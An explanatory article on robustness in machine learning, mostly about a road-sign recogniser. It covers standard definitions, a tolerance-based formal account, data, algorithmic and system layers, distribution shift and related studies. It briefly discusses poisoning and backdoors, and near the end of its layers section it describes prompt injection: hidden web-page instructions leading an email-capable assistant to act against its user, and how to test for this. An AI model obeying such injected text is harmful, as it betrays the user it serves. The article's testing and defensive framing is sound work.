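# Data, algorithmic and system robustness in machine learning

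## What robustness means in a machine learning system

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep performing acceptably when something changes. In machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, the change may be in the examples, in the inputs the program later receives, or in the equipment around it. Robustness gets a lot of attention because machine learning programs often do well in tests and then badly in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, describes a program that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. During training it did as well as certified eye doctors, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

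### From training data to deployed system

A road-sign recogniser, for example, is a program in a car that finds traffic signs in the camera image and names them. Its developers begin with training data, in this case photographs of signs labelled with their correct names. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels, and the result is the trained model. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) points out that many researchers use "algorithm" and "model" interchangeably, though an algorithm is a procedure and a model is what the procedure produces. The developers also keep some labelled photographs out of training. They use one batch, the validation data, to choose between candidate models, and another, the test data, to estimate how often the chosen model will be wrong.

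In a car, a model works only as part of a deployed system that also includes the camera, the chip, the software that links successive video frames, whatever acts on the model's output (such as a dashboard display or the brakes), and the driver.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which issue joint standards under the name ISO/IEC, divide the life of an AI system into seven stages. ISO/IEC (2022) set out this life cycle in a general vocabulary of AI, and ISO/IEC (2025), in a draft standard on testing neural networks (the kind of model behind most image recognition), attach robustness work to each stage. For the recogniser it would go roughly like this:

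- Inception: the developers write down what the recogniser is for, which disturbances it should withstand and how they will measure that.
- Design and development: they gather the photographs, train the model and prepare the tests.
- Verification and validation: they measure how far performance drops under each disturbance, and under combinations that make sense, such as fog at night.
- Deployment: they move the model onto the car's chip. If the chip uses coarser arithmetic, the move can itself change how robust the model is.
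- Operation and monitoring: they keep collecting images from the road and check them against the original thresholds.
- Re-evaluation: they repeat the original tests on data that represent the roads as they are by then.
- Retirement: they make a final assessment, mainly for the benefit of whoever builds the successor.

A model that goes on learning after release needs continuous validation as well, on both the new data and the old.

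Things can go wrong at most of these points, and some of the problems have names. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, as when the recogniser was trained on summer photographs and is then used in snow. Poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to change what the model learns, for instance by adding images of stop signs labelled as speed limits. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model err. The alteration can be physical. Freiesleben and Grote mention a coloured patch that, when placed in the scene, disabled the part of a self-driving car's vision that tracks motion.

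### The trouble with "any circumstances"

ISO/IEC (2021) defines robustness as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note in the document, it mainly deals with changes in input data, but the definition is broad enough to include hardware failure. A later ISO/IEC standard, quoted on the software quality reference site arc42, keeps "any circumstances" but replaces "performance", which software engineers tend to use to mean speed, with "functional correctness".

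Read literally, the word "any" in the definition excludes every system. A sign recogniser, for example, fails when its camera is covered. Freiesleben and Grote make the point more generally using the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results on the limits of learning methods. They argue that every model's performance drops under some conditions of use. Testing could never confirm the property either, since any list of passed tests leaves out circumstances that nobody tried. A smaller problem is that the phrase "its level of performance" leaves unclear how much performance can drop and still count as maintained.

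NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards institute, uses a milder wording from another ISO/IEC document, "under a variety of circumstances". A system can at least satisfy that, but the wording doesn't specify which circumstances. In *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which discusses the duty of robustness that the European Union's AI Act places on high-risk systems, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues think that definitions this general are of little practical use. They want an assessor to establish first what should be robust and what it should be robust to.

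Engineers who test systems already assess robustness against particular conditions. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) apply their method to a driverless regional train. They consider it generally impractical to measure an AI system's overall robustness, so they break the concern down into specific conditions, such as fog or heavy rain, for which they can write requirements that are either true or false. These conditions would hardly matter for a vehicle that never leaves a factory building.

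The 2025 ISO/IEC draft repeats the "any circumstances" wording of the old definition, but its testing requirements are much closer to Freiesleben and Grote's account. The organisation must document the intended domain of use and the atypical conditions it has in mind, and set a threshold before the assessment. If the drop in performance stays below the threshold, the system counts as robust in that respect.

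### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

On that account, robustness is a relation with four parts. The target is the quantity that should stay stable, say the recogniser's accuracy, the share of signs it names correctly. The modifier is the thing that changes, say the fog. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, perhaps every density of fog down to a visibility of 100 metres. The tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. In symbols:

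for every m in D, d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here T is the target under ordinary conditions, M is the modifier, m is a particular state of M, D is the domain, d is a measure of distance and α is the tolerance. The expression do(M = m), from the mathematics of causation, means that someone sets the modifier to m rather than selecting cases where it happened to be m.

Suppose accuracy is 95% in clear weather and 88% in fog, a distance of 7 percentage points. The recogniser is robust to fog if the tolerance α is 10 points, since 7 ≤ 10, but not if it is 5. The recogniser is the same in both cases, so a manufacturer that chooses α after seeing the result can decide whether the recogniser counts as robust. The draft standard therefore requires the threshold to be fixed first. The right tolerance depends on how much harm an error can do. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a program that supports clinical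 decisions much less room than one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

How to measure a drop in accuracy is also a choice. A fall from 95% to 88% can be reported as a loss of 7 percentage points, which sounds modest, or as a rise in errors from 5 to 12 per hundred signs, which is more than double.

The phrase "for every m" means that the drop in accuracy must stay within the tolerance in every state in the domain, however rare that state is. Say the 88% came from moderate fog, and that accuracy is 93% in light fog and 81% in dense fog. The drops are 2, 7 and 14 points. Their average is just under 8, but at a tolerance of 10 the recogniser fails because of the drop in dense fog. Freiesleben and Grote see this as a difference from uncertainty estimates, which weight each scenario by its probability. If the manufacturer removes dense fog from the domain, the recogniser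 passes, and that may be legitimate for a car that does not drive itself in dense fog. However, the robustness claim is then narrower, and the manufacturer ought to say so.

The do(M = m) part is the easiest to neglect. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports on a sign recogniser tested on vehicle hardware. In a video shot in rain, its score for finding signs fell to 61.20% on a standard measure that counts a find as correct if the predicted box sufficiently overlaps the true one. But signs appeared in only 21% of the frames of the rain video, against 71% in a video of dense city traffic. The two recordings differ in more than the rain, so the gap between their scores does not cleanly measure the effect of rain. To measure that, a tester would want the same signs with and without rain. The results also depend on the target. While the score for finding signs fell, the share of signs classified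 correctly rose slightly, to 72.70%, because the surrounding software keeps earlier labels in place when rain lowers the model's confidence.

*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a subtler case. Its system, which combines cameras with laser ranging, missed 0.52% of signs in clear weather, 0.72% in fog and 0.34% in moderate rain. The paper attributes the lower rate in rain to cars slowing down in bad weather, which keeps each sign in view for more frames. Slower driving is a consequence of the rain, so the formula rightly includes its effect when measuring how well the whole car copes with rain. Measuring how well the detector finds signs through rain requires holding the speed fixed as well.

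Many published results compare the robustness of systems without applying a tolerance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tests road-sign classifiers on images with increasing amounts of snow. Between a mild and a severe level, the test accuracy of ordinary classifiers dropped by nearly 40%. Accuracy dropped by 20 to 25% for classifiers trained on the same data with a method that searches for difficult snowy versions of the images. This large improvement came from the training method alone. The experiment shows that the second kind of classifier is more robust, but not that it is robust enough, since both kinds would still fail a tolerance of 10 points.

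Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, stress that evidence of robustness to one type of change does not establish robustness to another, so a recogniser that works in fog may still make errors when a sticker is added. Freiesleben and Grote also allow almost anything in the making of a model to be the modifier, as long as it comes before the target, including the selection of photographs, the learning algorithm and the conditions on the road. Sorting these modifiers by where they enter gives separate data, algorithmic and system layers of robustness.

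### Generalisation, reliability, resilience and security

Generalisation, in the narrow statistical sense, is low error on new data of the same kind as the training data. Freiesleben and Grote treat it as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. For example, an image recogniser that fails on new photographs taken in the same weather as its training set would not count as robust to fog.

Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. A recogniser that works every day for ten years in a sunny country is reliable there, even if it would fail in snow.

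NIST define resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. If low sun blinds the camera for two seconds and the recogniser then recovers, it is resilient, even if its accuracy during those two seconds fell far outside the tolerance. In another draft, ISO/IEC (2024) define resilience as providing the required capability "when faced with adversity", which is closer to robustness.

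Security deals with people who intend harm, so it overlaps only partly with robustness. Adversarial examples and poisoning belong to both subjects. Fog is a problem for robustness but not for security, and the theft of a model is a security problem even if the model's accuracy never changes.

The terminology is less consistent than these distinctions suggest. Wang and colleagues found one ISO/IEC standard that classifies robustness as part of reliability and two others that classify reliability as part of robustness.

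### Why a robust system can still be untrustworthy

Trustworthiness is broader than robustness and covers the properties that justify relying on an AI system. NIST lists accuracy and robustness as contributing to whether a system is valid and reliable. Its other properties of trustworthiness are safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness.

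Robustness cannot replace the other characteristics of trustworthiness, which in NIST's view is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. The formula only compares a system's performance with that same system's performance under ordinary conditions. A recogniser that names 60% of signs correctly in sunshine and 59% in fog is robust to fog at any tolerance of a point or more, but it is too inaccurate to be safe. A robust system can also be unfair, meaning that it treats people differently without justification. If the recogniser reads signs in one language far worse than in another in all weathers, its accuracy is stable but drivers in one region carry more of the risk. A fog test would not reveal this, nor would it show whether the recogniser sends footage of passers-by to the manufacturer (privacy), whether anyone could explain why it misread a sign before a crash (explainability), or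 whether anyone would have to answer for the error (accountability).

Improving robustness may worsen other properties of a system, and Owotogbe and colleagues list accuracy, explainability, fairness and privacy among them. Researchers disagree about how firm the trade-off with accuracy is. Wang and colleagues describe several studies of it in training against adversarial examples. They also describe experiments by Yang and colleagues, who combined robust training with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. The combination improved generalisation, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. A developer who reports a gain in robustness should also report accuracy in clear weather, because a model's accuracy may drop less in fog only because it was lower to begin with.

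## How the three layers are defined and separated

*Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a review for people who build AI products, describes AI robustness at the levels of data, algorithms and systems. The review calls this list non-exhaustive and explains each level through examples rather than definitions.

The data-level discussion covers distribution shift. Its example is a self-driving car whose vision works in sunshine, but which developers must also train and test at night and in rain.

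The algorithm level covers attacks. Some attackers alter the input of a trained model, and others poison the training data. They can make these changes in feature space, by altering the numbers the model receives, or in problem space, by altering the real object those numbers come from. Someone trying to get past a face-verification program, for example, can easily wear glasses with an adversarial pattern but can hardly edit the image in the computer's memory. Li and colleagues also include model stealing at this level. Stealing a model doesn't change its behaviour, but the thief can use the stolen knowledge to construct adversarial examples.

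At the system level, the paper discusses "illegal inputs". An image with a very high resolution may make an image recogniser hang. A car's lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, may pick up beams from another car's lidar. Someone may also hold up a photograph or wear a mask to fool a face recogniser.

### Place and intent

Several of Li and colleagues' examples are grouped by whether anyone intends harm, although the names of the levels suggest grouping by where a disturbance enters. Poisoning enters through the training data, yet it appears under algorithms with the other attacks. Rain reaches a finished model through its input, just as an adversarial example does, yet it appears under data. Neither principle explains why, in face recognition, patterned glasses come under algorithms and masks under systems, since in both cases a person wears something in front of a camera in order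 to be misidentified. One difference is that the glasses exploit peculiarities of what the model has learned, whereas a mask may simply look like another face.

This does little harm in a checklist. Li and colleagues return to poisoning under data preparation, where developers can remove suspicious samples, and under algorithm design, where they can repair the trained model. It becomes a problem if a manufacturer uses the levels to divide up work. The data team might look for accidental errors in the labels and leave sabotage to the algorithm team, which may never look at the photographs.

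Researchers in conventional computing faced this problem earlier and kept the two principles apart. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arises during development or use, whether it lies inside or outside the system, and whether someone introduced it maliciously. Eight two-way choices would give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. In a scheme like this, if a tired worker and a saboteur each label a stop sign as a speed limit, their faults are in the same place and differ only in motive.

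### Sorting by modifier and target

A cleaner version of the three layers sorts by the modifier (what changes) and the target (what should stay stable), and records intent separately:

- Data robustness: the modifier is the training set, and the target is the performance of the model that comes out of training. Performance should hold up when the training data are noisy, incomplete, out of date or tampered with.
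- Algorithmic robustness: the training data are taken as given. The modifier is the model's input, and the target is its output, which should stay acceptable when the input is altered.
- System robustness: the modifier is a part of the deployed whole (the sensors, software, model, hardware or people) or something in its surroundings. The target is how well the whole does its job.

Each layer needs a different experiment. To test data robustness, developers retrain the sign recogniser on an altered set of photographs and compare the resulting models. To test algorithmic robustness, they keep one trained model and alter the images they show it. To compare learning methods, they train a model with each method on the same photographs, then alter the images they show the models in the same way. To test system robustness, they run the whole car with a dirty lens, for example, and check whether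 it still obeys the signs.

This rule moves poisoning from Li and colleagues' algorithm level to the data layer, since the attacker changes the training set. Other work supports the move. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, list poisoning among the problems that testers should look for in data. Freiesleben and Grote count it as a kind of adversarial robustness but set it aside when discussing adversarial examples, because it alters the training data rather than the data a model receives in use. The disadvantage is that a security team facing a single attacker who both poisons photographs and puts stickers on signs has to work in more than one layer.

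Model stealing belongs to none of the three layers because it is purely a security problem, and Zhang and colleagues classify it the same way. If the attacker later uses the stolen knowledge to make an adversarial example, that example belongs to the algorithmic layer.

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025), a scheme for rating the trustworthiness of AI systems, uses a similar rule. It defines robustness as the stability of key performance indicators when the training data, the input data, the model or the application space changes. Adding a separate entry for the model is sensible because, with only three layers, a step such as compressing the finished recogniser to fit the car's chip has to count as a change to one part of the system.

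### Other ways to divide robustness

Zhang and colleagues, whose survey covers 144 papers on testing, divide a machine learning system by component. They measure robustness as a loss of correctness:

r = E(S) − E(δ(S))

E(S) is the probability that the system S gives the right label. δ(S) is the same system after a disturbance to one of its components, such as the data, the learning program (the code that trains the model) or the framework (the software library that code uses). If a recogniser labels 95% of signs correctly, and 91% after a bug enters its training code, then r, the drop in the probability of a correct label, is 0.04. A larger r means a less robust system.

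This division highlights bugs that the three layers can miss. A mistake in the training code changes neither the photographs nor the images the model later receives, and the training code is not part of the deployed car. The mistake fits best in the algorithmic layer, since the learning method is at fault, but that layer's definition mentions only altered inputs. However, Zhang and colleagues use "data" for training, validation and test data, so they group a wrong label in the training set with a blurred image in the test set. Their survey also leaves out hardware because it covers software testing.

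*A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), which summarises 380 papers, groups remedies instead of faults. The remedies involve processing the training data, designing and training the model, or post-processing the trained model. For a recogniser that misreads altered signs, developers could add altered signs to the training photographs, change the loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce), or attach a second model that screens incoming images. This grouping helps engineers who want to know their options, but a remedy may apply at a different stage from the one where the problem arose. Adding altered signs changes the training data, even though the original photographs may have been fine. Some remedies for backdoors work on the finished model, long after someone tampered with the data.

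A more common division, as Tamponi and colleagues note, is between adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation, and natural robustness, which concerns changes that occur without an attacker. The two require different tests. Testers can assess robustness to fog by sampling the weather that the car is likely to meet. To assess adversarial robustness, they have to search for inputs that make the system fail, as an attacker would. They also need a threat model, which Owotogbe and colleagues define as the assumptions about what an attacker can know and do.

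The division is little help in deciding where to look, though. Poisoned labels and stickers on signs are both adversarial, but checking the training photographs will not reveal a sticker on a sign. Ordinary mistakes also fit poorly, since a programmer's bug is neither an attack nor a natural disturbance like fog. Avižienis and colleagues include mistakes in their classification, as well as deliberate faults without malice, which they say generally result from trade-offs. For example, an engineer might choose a cheaper camera knowing that it works poorly at night.

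*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets the Act's article on robustness as covering data drift, adversarial attacks and component malfunctions. This list resembles Li and colleagues' levels and, like them, mixes kinds of change (drift and malfunction) with a motive (adversarial). An auditor applying the list literally might not know whether to classify a deliberately broken sensor as an attack or a malfunction.

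### Hard cases

Sorting by modifier and target places some cases in one layer and others in two:

| Case | What changes | What should hold | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog missing from the training set | Whether the training set contains foggy photographs | Accuracy of the resulting model in fog | Data |
| | The fog in the model's input | The label the model gives | Algorithmic |
| Mislabelled image | A label in the training set | Accuracy of the resulting model | Data |
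| Backdoor | Tampered images in the training set | Accuracy of the resulting model, including when the trigger is present | Data |
| | The trigger in the model's input | The label the model gives | Algorithmic |
| Sticker on a sign | The look of the sign in the model's input | The label the model gives | Algorithmic |
| | The sign at the roadside | Whether the car stops | System |
| Faulty image-resizing step | Software between the camera and the model | Whether the car obeys the sign | System |
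| | The same software, when it prepares the training photographs | Accuracy of the resulting model | Data |
| Prompt injection | Text in the model's input | The model's answer | Algorithmic |
| | A web page that an assistant opens | Whether the assistant does only what its user wants | System |

Fog fits two layers because a distribution shift is a difference between two sets of data, and a tester can vary either set. Developers might find both that the recogniser reads foggy signs once they add foggy photographs to its training set, and that a different learning method copes with fog without any such photographs. Li and colleagues add that researchers also treat distribution shift as a problem of generalisation, using that word more broadly than in its narrow statistical sense.

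A mislabelled image belongs to the data layer alone if it is in the training set. A wrong label in the test set does not change the model, but it distorts its measured accuracy. If 10 of 1,000 test images have wrong labels, a recogniser that makes no mistakes will score 99%.

A backdoor involves two changes, the tampering and the appearance of the trigger, which may come months later. In between, the backdoor resembles what Avižienis and colleagues call a dormant fault, which produces no error until a particular input activates it. Li and colleagues describe how defenders can remove suspicious samples before training or prune neurons (the small computing units of a neural network) from the trained model. Pruning relies on the observation that the neurons involved in a backdoor usually stay inactive on harmless inputs.

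The layer a fault belongs to can also differ between organisations. If the manufacturer buys a trained recogniser that already contains a backdoor, the supplier has a data problem. The manufacturer may have no training data to inspect, so it would treat the recogniser as a faulty part of the car. Owotogbe and colleagues found that practitioners worry about this sort of dependence on suppliers. They derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from the literature and put them to 128 practitioners, whose comments led to one further requirement, on external components and supply chains.

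A sticker on a stop sign can test algorithmic or system robustness, depending on whether the test measures the model's output or the car's behaviour. The recogniser may mislabel the sign while the car still stops because its map shows a junction there. The model's output then fails the test, even though the car passes.

The resizing step shrinks each camera image to the model's input size. If the step distorts images only on the car, the model itself is sound, and a test with correctly resized images will not reveal the problem. But if the same faulty code also prepared the training photographs, the model has learned from distorted signs and may read them quite well. Correcting the code on the car alone could then make the recogniser worse, because the new images would differ from those it was trained on.

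In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material a language model reads, and the model may follow them against its user's wishes. An assistant that summarises web pages and can send emails can be tested for this at two layers. At the algorithmic layer, a tester compares the model's answers to the same page with and without the hidden instruction. At the system layer, the tester checks whether the assistant sends an unwanted email. If the software asks the user to confirm every email, the user can block an unwanted one even when the model has followed the instruction.

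### Layers and lifecycle stages

It is easy to confuse the layers with the stages of the lifecycle, because data robustness sounds like a job for the people who collect data and system robustness like a job for those who deploy the product. In practice, work on each layer can take place at every stage. For the sign recogniser, methods of the kind that Li and colleagues, Tocchetti and colleagues and Owotogbe and colleagues survey could be arranged like this:

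| Stage | Data robustness | Algorithmic robustness | System robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Correct the labels and record where each photograph came from | Add copies of photographs with blur or noise | Build test data that include sensor faults |
| Training | Use a learning method that tolerates wrong labels | Train on adversarial examples | Train a second model to screen camera images |
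| Testing | Probe the model for backdoors | Look for the smallest alteration that causes an error | Simulate the car, then connect its real hardware |
| Deployment | Compare road images with the training set | Reject answers that have low confidence | Provide a fallback and let the driver take over |
| Monitoring | Watch for drift and retrain | Watch for altered inputs | Log failures of parts and review them |

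A fault can also enter at one stage and be discovered at another. Suppose a contractor preparing the data labels every end-of-speed-limit sign as a speed limit sign. The developers then split the photographs at random into training, validation and test data, so all three contain the error. The model learns the wrong label, and its wrong answers are scored as correct in testing. Nobody may notice the error until the model is used in cars on the road.

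Freiesleben and Grote describe a similar problem with shortcuts, where a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not in general. They imagine a program that detects COVID-19 in X-rays from clinicians' notes on the images. It may do well in tests and fail in a hospital where the images have no notes. Developers could catch the problem earlier with images from elsewhere, but for a rare or new disease such images may not exist.

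Monitoring does not always help. According to Bayram and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, true labels for production data may be expensive, late or unobtainable. Developers can still compare the distribution of new inputs with an earlier one and raise an alarm if the difference passes a threshold. This comparison would not expose the contractor's error, because only the labels were wrong.

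New data faults can also arise after deployment. Avižienis and colleagues regard maintenance as a form of development that can introduce faults in the same ways, and retraining is an example. If the manufacturer retrains the recogniser on road images it has labelled itself, the recogniser's old errors become new training labels. Sometimes the model causes the shift that makes retraining necessary. Freiesleben and Grote cite a program for estimating borrowers' default risk, which some applicants learned to game after a few months. Its developers could retrain it on the new applications, but applicants could then adapt to the retrained version too.

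### Whether the layers are really distinct

Even under these definitions, the layers may not be separate. Bayram and Ahmed observe that an algorithm's robustness is mostly tied to the quality of its data, because robustness largely consists of withstanding disturbances in data and generalising from training examples. They divide a deployed system into automation, data operations and model operations, and discuss distribution shift under data operations.

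Even adversarial examples, the standard problem of the algorithmic layer, may come partly from the data. According to the explanation that Freiesleben and Grote consider dominant in recent research, models use every pattern in their training data that helps them predict, and attackers manipulate the patterns that mean nothing to humans. Zhang and colleagues also point out that testers may be unable to tell where a fault lies, because errors can grow or fade as they pass from one component to another.

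I think this criticism holds for individual failures. When a recogniser misreads a sign in fog, more training photographs taken in fog might have prevented the error, but so might a different learning method or a car that slows down in fog. There may be no fact about which layer was at fault.

However, categories can be useful even when they overlap. Avižienis and colleagues sort their 31 combinations into development faults, physical faults and interaction faults, and acknowledge that these groups partially overlap. A production defect in a chip, for example, is both a development fault and a physical one. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues note that properties such as correctness, robustness and fairness may share root causes but show up differently in a system's behaviour, and they recommend treating each property independently. The same reasoning supports separating the three layers, since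 retraining on altered photographs and showing altered images to a fixed model are different experiments, even if both concern the same weakness.

In test planning, gaps between the layers are more dangerous than overlaps. The manufacturer wastes some money if two teams both examine how the recogniser handles fog, but a bug in training code that no team checks may reach cars on the road. The layers are much less suitable for statistics about the causes of failures, because a manufacturer could count the misread sign in the fog three times, once in each layer.

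## Robustness to flawed or altered training data

A training set may lack examples of cases the model will have to handle, contain errors, or have been tampered with. Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. For example, a filter that removes unusual photographs to guard against tampering may also remove the only ones taken in fog.

### Gaps in coverage

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y its correct label. P(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, P(y) how often each label occurs, and P(y|x) how probable each label is for a given image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes kinds of distribution shift by what changes between training and use:

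- Covariate shift: P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Rain becomes more common, but a stop sign in the rain is still a stop sign.
- Label shift: P(y) changes while P(x|y), the look of the images that belong to each label, stays the same. A car that moves from city streets to motorways meets fewer stop signs and more speed limits.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) itself changes. If a country switches from miles to kilometres per hour without redesigning its signs, the same image of a "50" has a new correct label.

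After a concept shift the old labels are wrong, so the developers need new ones. Label shift is easier to handle if they know how often each label now occurs. Suppose a recogniser trained on equal numbers of 30 and 80 speed-limit signs gives a dirty sign equal odds of being either. On a road with four times as many 80s as 30s, the odds become four to one in favour of 80, so the recogniser should classify the sign as an 80.

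Covariate shift can lower accuracy without any change in how well the model handles each condition. Take a recogniser that is 99% accurate in sun and 80% accurate in rain. On a test set with 95% sunny and 5% rainy images it scores

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% = 98.05%.

In a wetter region, where 40% of the images show rain, it scores

0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 80% = 91.4%.

The change in weather alone more than quadruples the errors, from 1.95 to 8.6 per hundred signs. In the first test set, rain appears in only 5% of the images but causes over half of the errors (1 out of 1.95). *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) asks whether a model with 99% test accuracy has learned every subset of its data, including subsets that its developers never considered. An overall average cannot answer that question. Separate scores for sun and rain give more information,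 but only about conditions that someone thought to separate.

Collecting more photographs in the old proportions may not help much either. Write R(train) for the error on the training photographs, R(same) for the error on new photographs from the same mix, and R(road) for the error in use. Then

R(road) = R(train) + [R(same) − R(train)] + [R(road) − R(same)].

The first bracket is the gap that classical theory deals with, and it shrinks as the training set grows. The second bracket comes from the shift. In the example it is 8.6 − 1.95 = 6.65 points, and it stays that large until the recogniser gets better in rain.

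### Reweighting, augmentation and the worst-off group

Reweighting adjusts training to reflect the mix of conditions expected in use by multiplying each example's loss by the ratio of its condition's frequency in use to that condition's frequency in training. If 5% of the training photographs are rainy but 40% will be in the wetter region, each rainy photograph gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, and each sunny one gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63.

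Reweighting assumes that P(y|x) has not changed, that the developers know the new mix, and that the training set contains some examples of every condition in that mix. If it has no snow, the ratio for snow has a zero denominator, and no weight can make up for the missing photographs. Reweighting also adds no information. If 500 rainy photographs are weighted to count as 4,000, they still show only 500 scenes, and a wrong label on one of them counts eight times as much.

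Augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as photographs with artificial rain. The developers have to assume that the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged and that the altered copies resemble the data the model will receive in use. Mirroring photographs, a common form of augmentation, can violate the first assumption because a mirrored "keep left" sign looks like a "keep right" sign.

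A third approach trains for the worst-off group. The developers divide the data into groups, such as sun and rain, and look for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

minimise over models f: the maximum over groups g of the average loss of f on g.

Suppose the choice is between the recogniser above (99% in sun, 80% in rain) and a second one that scores 96% in sun and 90% in rain. Ordinary training on the 95/5 mix selects the first, which averages 98.05% against 95.7%. Worst-group training selects the second, because its lowest score is 90% instead of 80%. In the wetter region the second is more accurate, with 93.6% against 91.4%. The two are equally accurate when rain makes up 3/13 of the images, or about 23%.

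With this method, developers don't need to predict which mixture of groups the model will encounter, because a model that scores at least 90% in every group scores at least 90% on any mixture of them. However, they must know the groups and have enough examples of each. The guarantee covers only mixtures of these groups, and it requires P(y|x) to stay the same within each group. If a group has a high loss because many of its labels are wrong, the method concentrates on fitting those errors.

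In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. In most of the pairs, they controlled the flaw in the training data. A property might be rare, absent, or tied to one label, as when every stop sign is photographed at dusk. The tied properties were the hardest to overcome, even when counterexamples made up 1% of the training data.

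Worst-group training made little difference to average accuracy on balanced test sets. On the controlled datasets, a small standard network averaged 62.4%, and GroupDRO, the best-known worst-group method, raised this to 63.3%. Randomly altering the training images raised it to 71.5%, and pretraining the network on a large general collection of photographs raised it to 81.5% without any special method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GroupDRO, because worst-group methods are not designed to improve average accuracy.

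### From artificial corruption to natural shifts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined whether robustness to synthetic changes in images predicts robustness to natural ones. This matters because adding noise or fake fog to a test image is much easier than collecting real photographs of everything a model might be used on. The study ran 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. The classifiers sorted photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled images. The synthetic shifts used artificial noise, blur, weather and adversarial examples, while the natural shifts used unmodified images, such as video frames or objects in unusual settings. For the natural shifts, the study used test sets that people had checked, since wrong test labels could otherwise look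 like a loss of robustness.

They first had to separate robustness from plain accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate after the shift, but it has lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore compared each model with what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same acc₁ typically reach. Taori and colleagues called ρ effective robustness. If standard models that score 90% usually fall to 78%, a model that falls from 90% to 81% has an effective robustness of 3 points. A model can gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate on both test sets, so they also checked whether each technique raised shifted accuracy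 compared with the same model without it.

Robustness to synthetic changes barely carried over to natural shifts. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers had built by repeating the original procedure. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 none.) Training on larger and more varied data helped most, but only slightly. In the best case, training on 300 million images cut the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but another model trained on the same images showed no benefit.

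The result is weaker evidence about fog than it may seem, because ImageNetV2 involves no deliberate change in weather. Taori and colleagues also reported exceptions, including a model trained with synthetic alterations that had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) make the more basic objection that measuring robustness to covariate shift by accuracy lacks a theoretical justification. They propose a measure that requires no correct labels, which would be useful for unlabelled road images.

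### Large pretrained models

Most of the models in the 2020 study had learned from ImageNet alone. Later models, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, did so well on drawings and paintings that many researchers credited them with a general ability to handle new kinds of image. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested a simpler explanation, that the web images used for training already included many drawings and paintings. They trained CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, on 57 million natural photographs, after filtering out drawings, paintings and other renditions. It recognised 17.8% of the objects in a cleaned set of renditions, while a version trained on a random sample of the same size, renditions included, recognised 39.6%. The two did about equally well on natural photographs.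 Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from having renditions in the training data, but not all of it, since 17.8% is still far above chance.

Large models can also do badly on specialised images. Jeon and colleagues tested seven pretrained models, including GPT-4o, without any further training. The models averaged 82% on the controlled datasets but only 32% on three real-world collections of wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. The small networks they were compared with had a considerable advantage, having been trained on data from those same collections. A poorly worded prompt could also lower a model's score by 37 points.

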